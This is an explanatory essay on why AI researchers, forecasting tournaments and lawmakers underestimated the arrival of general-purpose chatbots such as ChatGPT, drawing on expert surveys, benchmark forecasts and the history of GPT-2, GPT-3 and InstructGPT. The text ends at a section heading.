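# Why regulators and forecasters missed the rise of general-purpose chatbots

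## What there was to foresee between 2018 and 2022

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that converses with anyone who opens it and attempts whatever they type, such as a question about tax, a request for a birthday poem, or a bug in some code. The best known, ChatGPT, appeared in late 2022. In the four years before, governments were drafting their first laws and principles for artificial intelligence (AI), while researchers and forecasters recorded what they expected the technology to do. Most of them did not expect general-purpose chatbots, though a few did, at least in part. Judging how wrong anyone was takes care, because several different things arrived together in ChatGPT, and a person could have foreseen one without the others.

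### From one task to many

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. If each predicted word is added to the text and the program is run again, it can produce pages of writing. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions, without any instructions about what the text is for.

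Engineers usually built a language system for a specific purpose, which they could state plainly. To make a program that sorted customer complaints, they collected complaints with the right label attached to each and trained a system on them. By 2018 they often started from a language model instead of from nothing, but they still trained it on labelled examples of the task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that each new task needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They thought such a collection would be hard to assemble for many useful tasks, such as criticising a short story.

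Language models learn their tasks more or less by accident. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) contains an early explanation. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and text that varied happens to include demonstrations of many tasks. When a page prints a French sentence followed by its English version, a program can predict the English well only by doing something like translation. GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions without training aimed at these tasks, though it did all of them worse than specialised systems.

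GPT-3 was built the same way as GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues gave it each task as a plain-text instruction, sometimes with worked examples before the question, and never changed its parameters. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with known answers), GPT-3 got 64.3% right from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last figure equalled or beat the best systems trained specially for the test. On CoQA, where the questions are about a given passage, GPT-3 scored between 81.5 and 85 out of 100, up from GPT-2's 55. It still struggled on other reading tests. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for systems like this. "General-purpose model" means much the same thing, namely one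 model that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

A model can be good at predicting text without being helpful. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random web page would continue. A newer version, InstructGPT, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

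Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to do what the user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it. The company hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 requests. The contractors then ranked competing answers to about 33,000 requests, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers had GPT-3 answer about 31,000 requests and trained it to give more of the kinds of answer that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than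 a hundredth of the original's parameters.

Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took under 2% of the computing and data used in its original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this step as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could hardly get at. This is a problem for forecasts based on model size, because GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT were the same size, but an ordinary person would have found only InstructGPT much use.

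### What an outsider could try

Little of this happened in secret. What people outside the company could lay their hands on changed in steps:

- In February 2019 OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing but, fearing misuse, let researchers download only a much smaller version.
- In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 with its code. A person could now type a few sentences about anything and get related text back, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) explained to its readers.
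- In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 as a "text in, text out" service for almost any task in English, though only to applicants whom it let into a private test.
- By March 2021 the public could meet GPT-3 inside more than 300 apps, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), among them a search tool and a talking character from a virtual-reality film.
- In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once.
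- In January 2022 the InstructGPT models became the standard ones on that service, after more than a year of testing, and a plain request was now often enough.
- On 30 November 2022, a date that Willison (2025) marks as the chatbot's birthday, ChatGPT went online, free of charge and open to people who had never written a line of code.

The last step was technically rather small. OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT. The company started with a model that had finished training in early 2022 and added sample conversations in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant. Outsiders with a developer account could already give InstructGPT requests in ordinary English ten months before ChatGPT launched.

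It is unclear whether that outsider would have been impressed, because the evidence in early 2022 supported both enthusiasm and doubt. Brown and colleagues found that people struggled to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But when Gary Smith, a sceptic, asked it questions such as whether it was safe to walk downstairs in some odd way, the answers were plainly not human, judging by the account in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text. That was about half GPT-3's rate, but still a poor rate for a product.

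### Three events in one

The rise of general-purpose chatbots consisted of three events. One program became able to do thousands of language tasks (the capability), large numbers of people started using it within weeks (the mass use), and lawmakers found that they needed rules for a program with no particular purpose (the need for a legal category).

There was more warning about the models' capability than about anything else. In February 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had a weak form of the ability to learn a task from its prompt, and said it expected performance to improve with more computing and data, which it did. Bommasani and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the surprise when they write that this ability in GPT-3 was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin,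 Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised a meeting of researchers in October 2020, where one participant compared the steady gains from size to a law of physics. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey for general readers, also described how GPT-3 performed tasks it had never been trained for, and noted that GPT-2 mostly could not.

Test scores do not show how many people will use a model. OpenAI listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the likely uses of systems like GPT-2 in 2019, and Tamkin and colleagues listed chatbot behaviour among GPT-3's abilities, but neither list included an estimate of how many people would want them. OpenAI had better evidence internally. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted requests that customers had typed into the company's trial page, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 8.4% were chat.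 Only 3.5% were classification, a task that academic benchmarks favoured. These customers were already using the model much as the public later would, but they had sought it out, so their habits were weak evidence of what everyone else would do.

OpenAI's policy made mass use of general-purpose chatbots harder to picture. In 2020 the company reviewed every app before launch and considered apps especially open to misuse if they let users generate any text from any prompt, as general-purpose chatbots do.

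General-purpose models needed a legal category whether or not they became popular. Product-safety law assesses a product's risks in its intended use. *The European Union AI Act* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains why this suits products with a single purpose but fits badly when people can use one model for an almost unlimited range of purposes. A lawyer could have reached that conclusion from GPT-3 alone. Tamkin and colleagues reported in February 2021, two months before the European Commission proposed its AI law, that nobody could anticipate everything such a model might do, because it accepts any input. Bommasani and colleagues added that summer that it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system with specific users than about a model that others will adapt in unforeseen ways. Their point shows what a law organised by purpose would leave out, but it is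 also a respectable reason to regulate the finished products and not the model itself.

### What counts as a miss

People can miss an event in three ways. First, they can state an expectation that proves wrong. According to an account quoted in Willison (2023), some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Second, they can give a low probability to what then happens. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, skilled forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 57% on a benchmark of exam questions by June 2022, and thought the actual result, 68%, was very unlikely. Third, they can fail to ask about the event at all. For example, a survey might include a question about when a machine will write a passable history essay but none about how many schoolchildren will have such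 a machine at home.

A failure to foresee a development is hardest to prove when forecasters or regulators never raised it. They may not have thought of it, or they may have thought of it and judged it unlikely, too vague to forecast, or someone else's job. The drafters of a law may also have meant to deal with it later. An omission is stronger evidence of a failure if the same people had the relevant facts in front of them.

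All of this is easy to judge unfairly in hindsight, because once people learn how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four outcomes. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won also rated that outcome more likely, at 38.4% against 21.3% among those told no result. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different stories, which produced 24 such comparisons. In every one, students rated an outcome more likely when told it had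 happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

The groups in the Gurkha experiment had only 20 people each, so the exact figures deserve little weight. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Hundreds of other papers have studied hindsight bias in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. The bias is a safe enough reason for caution, whatever its size in any one case.

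Fischhoff also found that students' beliefs about the outcome changed which facts seemed to matter. Those who believed the British had won gave much more importance to the officers having learned caution late than those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Readers can easily make the same mistake with the history of chatbots. Someone who knows about ChatGPT will quickly notice the words "more capable dialogue agents" in OpenAI's 2019 post. But the post listed them with writing assistants, translation and better speech recognition, next to a second list of malicious uses, and a reader at the time had no particular reason to single them out.

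Hindsight bias makes records from before the event valuable, including survey answers, tournament entries, published extrapolations and draft laws. Saying in 2023 that the rise of chatbots had been obvious all along is not evidence that it was. An admission of surprise is somewhat better evidence because it runs against the bias. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that ChatGPT's leap had surprised him and many others. But even an honest admission leaves out how likely the speaker had previously thought such a leap was. The OpenAI betting pool is also weak evidence, because the account of it rests on what one employee said afterwards.

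A hypothetical example shows how to read the numerical forecasts that some forecasters made. Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the score of the best model on some benchmark in December. Her median is 50%, meaning she thinks the score is equally likely to be higher or lower than that. Her 80% credible interval runs from 40% to 65%, meaning she thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the score will fall in that range and a one-in-ten chance that it will be higher. In December the score is 72%, which is above her interval.

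The forecaster was wrong, but she may not be bad at her job, since even a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five. She should be judged on calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often things happen, and this takes many forecasts to measure. If she makes ten independent forecasts with 80% intervals, about eight results should fall inside them. If only three do, her intervals are almost certainly too narrow, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in a thousand sets of ten. If the other seven results are all above her intervals, she has also been underestimating the pace of progress.

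Forecasts about language models may not be independent, because one improvement in training can raise scores on arithmetic, law exams and programming in the same month. Ten such forecasts may therefore all fail for a single reason. Those failures show that the forecaster missed one thing, but they are much weaker evidence that her judgment is poor in general.

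## Surveys of AI researchers

In five surveys between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do various kinds of human work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a 2018 survey of people at conferences, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey that used the same two conferences as the first. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that includes Grace, repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) published both sets of results. These surveys are the most systematic record of what the field expected before ChatGPT. On the whole, participants expected machines to gain the skills of a chatbot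 years later than they did.

| Survey | Who took part | Responses | Year with an even chance that machines can do people's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 2061 (every task) |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | People at three AI conferences | 203, of which 164 complete | 2043 (90% of tasks), 2068 (99%) |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | Authors at the same two conferences as in 2016 | 524, of which 296 usable | 2060 (over 90% of tasks) |
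| 2022, Grace and colleagues | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 (every task) |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | Authors at those two and four other venues | 2,778 | 2047 (every task) |

### From three answers to one date

Most respondents had recently published at a leading machine-learning conference. They knew the technology well but were not practised forecasters. In 2023 the organisers paid respondents $50 to complete a questionnaire that they expected to take 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at everything. In every survey except the one in 2018, between 15% and 21% of those invited replied. The organisers found some differences between respondents and non-respondents, such as fewer highly cited researchers among those who replied, but nothing that seemed likely to change the results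 much.

In the AI Impacts surveys, a task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, even if none chose to. The organisers applied the same idea to "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked respondents to ignore how long businesses might take to adopt them.

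A random half of the respondents estimate, for each task, in how many years it will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimate how likely each task is to be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years version).

The organisers then fit a curve to the three answers to get a probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for how far the curve stretches out in time. If a researcher gives a task a 10% chance within 4 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40, one of these curves passes very close to all three points. A computer finds it by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers.

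Averaging comes next. If F₁(t) to F_N(t) are the chances that N researchers give the task by year t, the group's chance is the plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of the event happening by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the published date is 2050, although two of the three would name very different years.

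This method works poorly for tasks that machines can already do or will soon be able to do. Every curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so a task that machines can already do still gets a date in the future. A respondent in the fixed-years group who thinks a task is a year away can only write 100% next to all three dates, which is also what they would write if they thought it was five years away. Zhang and colleagues partly fixed this in 2019 by asking about 1, 5 and 10 years for individual tasks.

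### Essays, code and novels

In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 24 and 52 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They expected a program that could write short, readable Python code, such as a routine for sorting a list, by mid-2024. They gave dates in early 2026 for two tasks that people now hand to chatbots every day. One was to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The other was to answer open factual questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave goes on, better than an expert with internet access. They expected AI to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list in 2049.

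By 2019 the forecast date for the novel had moved earlier, to 2034, even though Zhang and colleagues had made the question harder. The book now had to reach the list publicly, whereas in 2016 a leading laboratory only had to be able to produce one of that quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the date may have moved because new language models such as Google's BERT impressed the respondents. They also made the essay question harder, asking for ten pages for a college class. Seventeen researchers answered the fixed-probabilities version of that question, and their median estimate was that AI would have an even chance of writing such an essay within ten years, by 2029.

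In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on programs, was writing short Python functions from plain descriptions, three years earlier than forecast in 2016. Planned Obsolescence credits ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, with the essay and the open questions, so these tasks also came about three years early. GPT-4 also did fairly well in college classes, about six years before the date the 2019 respondents gave. The novel is harder to judge because making the bestseller list depends on publishers and readers as well as on the writing.

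The forecasts from 2022 are harder to excuse. According to Planned Obsolescence, respondents that summer still expected the essay and the open questions to take years. But if a laboratory had a program that could do both by March 2023 at the latest, then in March 2022 a laboratory was less than a year from having one. Both tasks were therefore probably feasible, by the survey's own definition, before the questionnaire went out on 12 June. Anyone with an OpenAI account could have tested a language model on them in an afternoon. On 10 June, Zhang and colleagues had written that language models might already be able to manage the high-school essay and simple factual questions, but that nobody, to their knowledge, had tested them.

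The 2016 forecasts look better as a set. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the tasks had become possible by March 2023, where the forecasts implied nine. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero and always guessing 50% scores 0.25, so 0.21 is respectable but not impressive. Lengthening or shortening the forecast timelines by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score. The count depends on how strictly one reads the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that only two had clearly happened by the start of 2022, against about four expected.

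The total was accurate partly because opposite errors cancelled out. Language and programming advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected, as Planned Obsolescence points out, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. They expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about the start of 2022. They also expected a program to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, but none had done so by mid-2022.

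None of the 32 tasks required a single system that could do many of the others, so the forecasts applied equally if each task had its own program, such as one for essays and another for code. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to asking about a general-purpose model in their 2018 survey. They distinguished narrow systems that could together do 90% of the tasks people are paid for from a single broad system that could do as much by itself. Respondents expected the narrow systems in about 25 years and the broad one in about 33. The researchers also asked when narrow systems would do 50% of tasks, but they didn't ask this about a broad system because, according to a footnote, they did not envisage one that could do only half.

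ChatGPT was a broad system that could do some human work, often imperfectly. The questionnaire had no question about such a system because its designers assumed that generality would arrive last, after machines had mastered most tasks separately. This omission seems more serious than a three-year error in predicting when AI could write an essay, and more accurate answers from forecasters could not have corrected it.

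### The jump after ChatGPT

The headline date hardly changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), although GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT all came out in between. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues questioned 49 of the 2016 respondents again and found that the group's date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could easily be chance. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the headline date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

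ChatGPT is the obvious reason that respondents to the 2023 survey expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than respondents to the previous survey did. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but that explains almost none of the change, because respondents from the old and new venues gave dates within about three months of each other. Oddly, the forecasts for individual tasks did not shift as much. Grace and colleagues included the same 32 tasks in both surveys, and the predicted dates moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, with eleven tasks moving later.

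Part of the difference between the thirteen-year and one-year shifts is arithmetic. A date 37 years away has more room to move than one ten years away. The curve for high-level machine intelligence is also so flat in the middle that a modest change in probability moves the date a long way. In 2022, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 on a straight line between those points. A year later, they gave 50% by 2047. That is a real change of opinion, though it sounds smaller than thirteen years. The more distant forecast still moved more in proportion, by about a third of 37 years, compared with a tenth of ten years for the nearer one.

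The average also conceals differences between tasks. Among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities version, forecasts for seven tasks moved by a statistically significant amount, all to earlier dates, and five of the seven tasks involved language or speech. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved most, by about six years. The one for answering questions that have no settled answer, such as what causes birth and death rates to fall as countries develop, moved by five. Researchers had evidently noticed what chatbots were good at. The forecast for writing a high-school essay moved by little more than a year, a change small enough to be chance. It may have moved so little because the predicted date was already close. In October 2023, the group's curve still put the essay in the future, but expected it second, after simple Python code.

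The most likely explanation for the rest is that researchers do not base their forecasts for all tasks on their forecasts for individual ones. If they did, those who expected the individual tasks soon would also tend to expect high-level machine intelligence soon. Zhang and colleagues looked for that correlation in 2019 and found none. Researchers seem instead to rely on a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and ChatGPT changed that impression for many of them at once. GPT-3 apparently had not, even though the paper describing it drew wide attention among AI researchers.

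Since 2016, the forecast date for all tasks together had moved earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compared had moved later. The curve is part of the reason. If researchers in 2016 expected something by 2019 and it had not happened by 2023, its date had to move later, however optimistic they had become.

### How much depends on the wording

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The two versions should produce the same answer, since both ask for points on the same curve. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and nobody knows which version is more accurate. One possible reason for the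 gap is that mentioning 10, 20 and 40 years makes those spans seem sensible, while people who have to supply the years themselves may start from something nearer.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a still bigger difference. Some respondents gave a date for "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the even-chance date for this was 2116, 69 years after the date for all tasks, even though a job is more or less a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

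Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, could not explain the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations, but offered several possibilities. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may predict when employers will replace workers, despite being told to consider only whether machines could do the job. The occupations group also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and these examples may have made full automation seem further away. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

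The organisers also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level during their time in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The survey therefore supports an estimate of 19 years based on past progress, 24 based on questions about tasks, or 93 based on questions about occupations.

Survey forecasts also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues combined people's curves by taking the median of each parameter instead of averaging the probabilities, since some evidence suggests that this gives more accurate forecasts. When they applied this method to the same answers from 2016, the predicted date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2049 to 2059. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved much less, to 2058.

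Experts also disagree with each other. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The 2018 and 2019 surveys used almost the same threshold, 90% of paid tasks, but their forecast dates were 17 years apart. Part of that gap may be because the 2018 sample included people at a conference on human-level AI, who tended to predict earlier dates.

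Any single year from these surveys therefore deserves little weight in policymaking. The changes over time are more informative, because AI Impacts asked the same question in the same two versions each time. In 2023 the estimate from even the more cautious version was 34 years, shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both versions combined. This makes the shift after ChatGPT hard to dismiss as a quirk of wording, but it doesn't show whether the new date is more accurate than the old one.

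### What language researchers thought of scale

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The analysis covers 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

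One statement was that existing methods, given as much computing power and data as might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would, the largest error for any statement in the survey. More than 72% thought the field was too focused on scaling up its models, and half thought that some important problems would need explicit representations of grammar or meaning drawn from linguistic theory. Six months before ChatGPT's release, 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak.

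The 17% should not count as a failed forecast of ChatGPT, because a person could reject such an extreme statement and still expect larger models to become very useful. ChatGPT also depended on human ratings, not only on size. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, a term Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. The sample was also skewed towards the United States, where 58% of respondents worked, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association.

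Researchers thought nearly three times as many of their colleagues believed scale would be enough as actually did, perhaps because those who believed it were prominent and had the most striking results. A civil servant who asked a language researcher in 2022 what the field believed would probably have heard that opinion was evenly split. If asked for a personal view, the researcher would probably have said that scale would not be enough. Neither answer would have given the civil servant much reason to hurry a law on general-purpose models.

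### Which work would go first

When governments began drafting AI rules, the best-known study of jobs at risk was *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, including most jobs in transport, much office and administrative support, and factory production. They thought jobs needing creativity, social skill or dexterity in untidy surroundings were safer, and found that risk fell as pay and education rose. By contrast, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), the economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks and found that AI, unlike earlier software and robots, was aimed at highly skilled work. So the idea that educated workers might be exposed was available, though Webb inferred it from patents and not from what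 language models could do.

The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected machines to master simple tasks, both physical and verbal, long before difficult or creative ones. They expected machines to fold laundry in about 2022, write simple code in 2024, write school essays in 2026, drive trucks in 2027 and do shop work in 2031. Their forecasts for writing a bestselling novel and working as a surgeon fell around the middle of the century. They thought their own occupation, AI research, would take much longer to automate, with regional estimates between 80 and 124 years.

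AI systems learned verbal tasks sooner than physical ones, and they learned easy and hard verbal tasks at about the same time. A model that could write a passable school essay could also draft a contract or find a mistake in a program, because it had learned all of them from the same text. No comparable store of recorded experience existed for folding a shirt. Ranking tasks by how hard people find them, or by how much training people need, does not account for this difference in data.

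After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers only partly updated their views about which occupations machines could take over. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be fully automated. The largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics, ahead of science, healthcare, management and the arts. This is somewhat less wrong than it looks, because a job is fully automatable only when a machine can do its hardest task, and a chatbot that writes most of a programmer's code may still be unable to do that one. Between 2022 and 2023, however, respondents to the fixed-probabilities version brought forward their date for automating AI researchers by about 22 years. They brought forward the date for surgeons by about six years and for shop assistants by three or four, and barely changed the date for truck drivers.

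## Forecasting tournaments on test scores

The researchers who answered these surveys gained nothing by being right, and many of the questions concerned events decades away. Forecasting tournaments ask mostly about things that anyone can check within a few years, such as the best score on a benchmark on a certain day, and their organisers pay the most accurate forecasters. Three tournaments held between 2019 and 2022 left detailed records of forecasts about AI. The forecasters had better incentives than the survey respondents, and many had more practice with probabilities, but on the whole they still underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise.

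### How a tournament works

A forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and a numerical question with a distribution, which she gives by shaping a curve on a screen or by naming percentiles. If her 95th percentile is 40, she thinks there is a 95% chance that the answer will be 40 or lower.

The organisers need a scoring rule that makes honesty pay, and the Brier score is one. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports r. The score she should expect, where lower is better, is:

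p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when r equals p. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports that and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

The forecasting website Metaculus has used a logarithmic score for numerical answers. The score depends on how much probability a forecaster gave to the region around the true answer, compared with an even spread over the whole range. It is positive if her forecast did better than the even spread. A forecaster who calls something nearly impossible gets a very low score if it happens.

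Organisers then pool the forecasts, often by taking the median, so that overly cautious and overly bold forecasts offset each other. This does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for other forecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, and make up about 1.5% of volunteers for such tournaments.

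Some early tournaments were designed with policymakers in mind, so a government that wanted numerical forecasts of AI in 2020 could find them. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes one that Metaculus ran with the AI Index between December 2018 and December 2019. The organisers used interviews to find 100 questions that policymakers should care about, and collected 2,700 predictions. On the questions whose answers were known by then, the forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.146, much better than guesswork.

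### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters earn money for accuracy. His research group had recently released MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best model scored 6.9%. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four dates.

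| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise what a person is doing in a short video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Name the object in a small picture that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

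Many of the forecasters considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Steinhardt (2022) described progress as "much faster than predicted" in the abstract of his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* When the forecasts came in, however, he had found them surprisingly high. The forecasters' median for June 2025 was 52%, and he was not sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. A model reached 50% three years early. By the start of 2025, the best score was 94.8%, the result recorded for Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025*.

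The 2022 forecast for MATH missed partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, which came from a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on 30 June, the day of the deadline. The best score until then had been about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and the forecast for 2023 would have been the one that was far too low. One paper raised the best score by more than 40 percentage points in a day, so a forecast for any particular date was bound to be unreliable.

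The forecasters were not pessimistic about AI in general, since they overestimated progress on the altered-picture test, which measures how well an image program resists deliberate attempts to mislead it. The results on that test and the video test were some distance from the forecasts, but the forecasters had given such scores a reasonable chance. The MATH and MMLU results were the only ones they had considered very unlikely.

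### How far out 50.3% was

A worked example gives a feel for the size of the MATH miss. It is an illustration and does not use Hypermind's actual curve. Take a forecaster whose median is 12.7% and who sees a 5% chance of anything above 20%. An ordinary bell curve suits percentages badly, because it runs below 0 and above 100. The usual remedy is to turn each score into odds (right answers per wrong answer) and take the logarithm:

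- 12.7% is odds of 0.145, with a logarithm of −1.93.
- 20% is odds of 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.39.
- 50.3% is odds of 1.01, with a logarithm of 0.01.

On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Here that distance is 0.54, so one standard deviation is 0.54 / 1.645, or 0.33. The result lies 1.94, or 5.9 standard deviations, above the median. On this curve, the chance of a score at least that high is about one in 500 million.

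Nobody has grounds for that much confidence about a new benchmark. A more cautious forecaster, with the same median but a 95th percentile of 30%, would still have given the result only about one chance in 600. Widening the curve a little doesn't solve the problem, because the risk is that the assumptions behind it are wrong. Suppose instead that the first forecaster keeps her curve but gives it only 90% weight. She puts the other 10% on the possibility that someone finds a much better method, in which case the score could be anything from 0 to 100. Her chance of a score above 50.3% rises to about 5%. If the score had come in near 12.7%, the hedge would have lowered the probability she gave to scores in that range by only about a tenth.

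Forecasters on Hypermind could not combine two probability curves, and on some questions the site limited how wide a curve could be. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong overall record, complained about these restrictions but did not think they excused his MATH forecast. He said he would probably have given more weight to high scores with a better tool, but he was still 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. The width limit may have mattered more on MMLU, where he saw a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without it.

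As a separate check, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group chosen for its good record and interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that did not limit the shape of the forecast curve. The June 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so the group saw only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score even four years later. The tournament's interface therefore cannot explain much of the miss on MATH.

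### The second round

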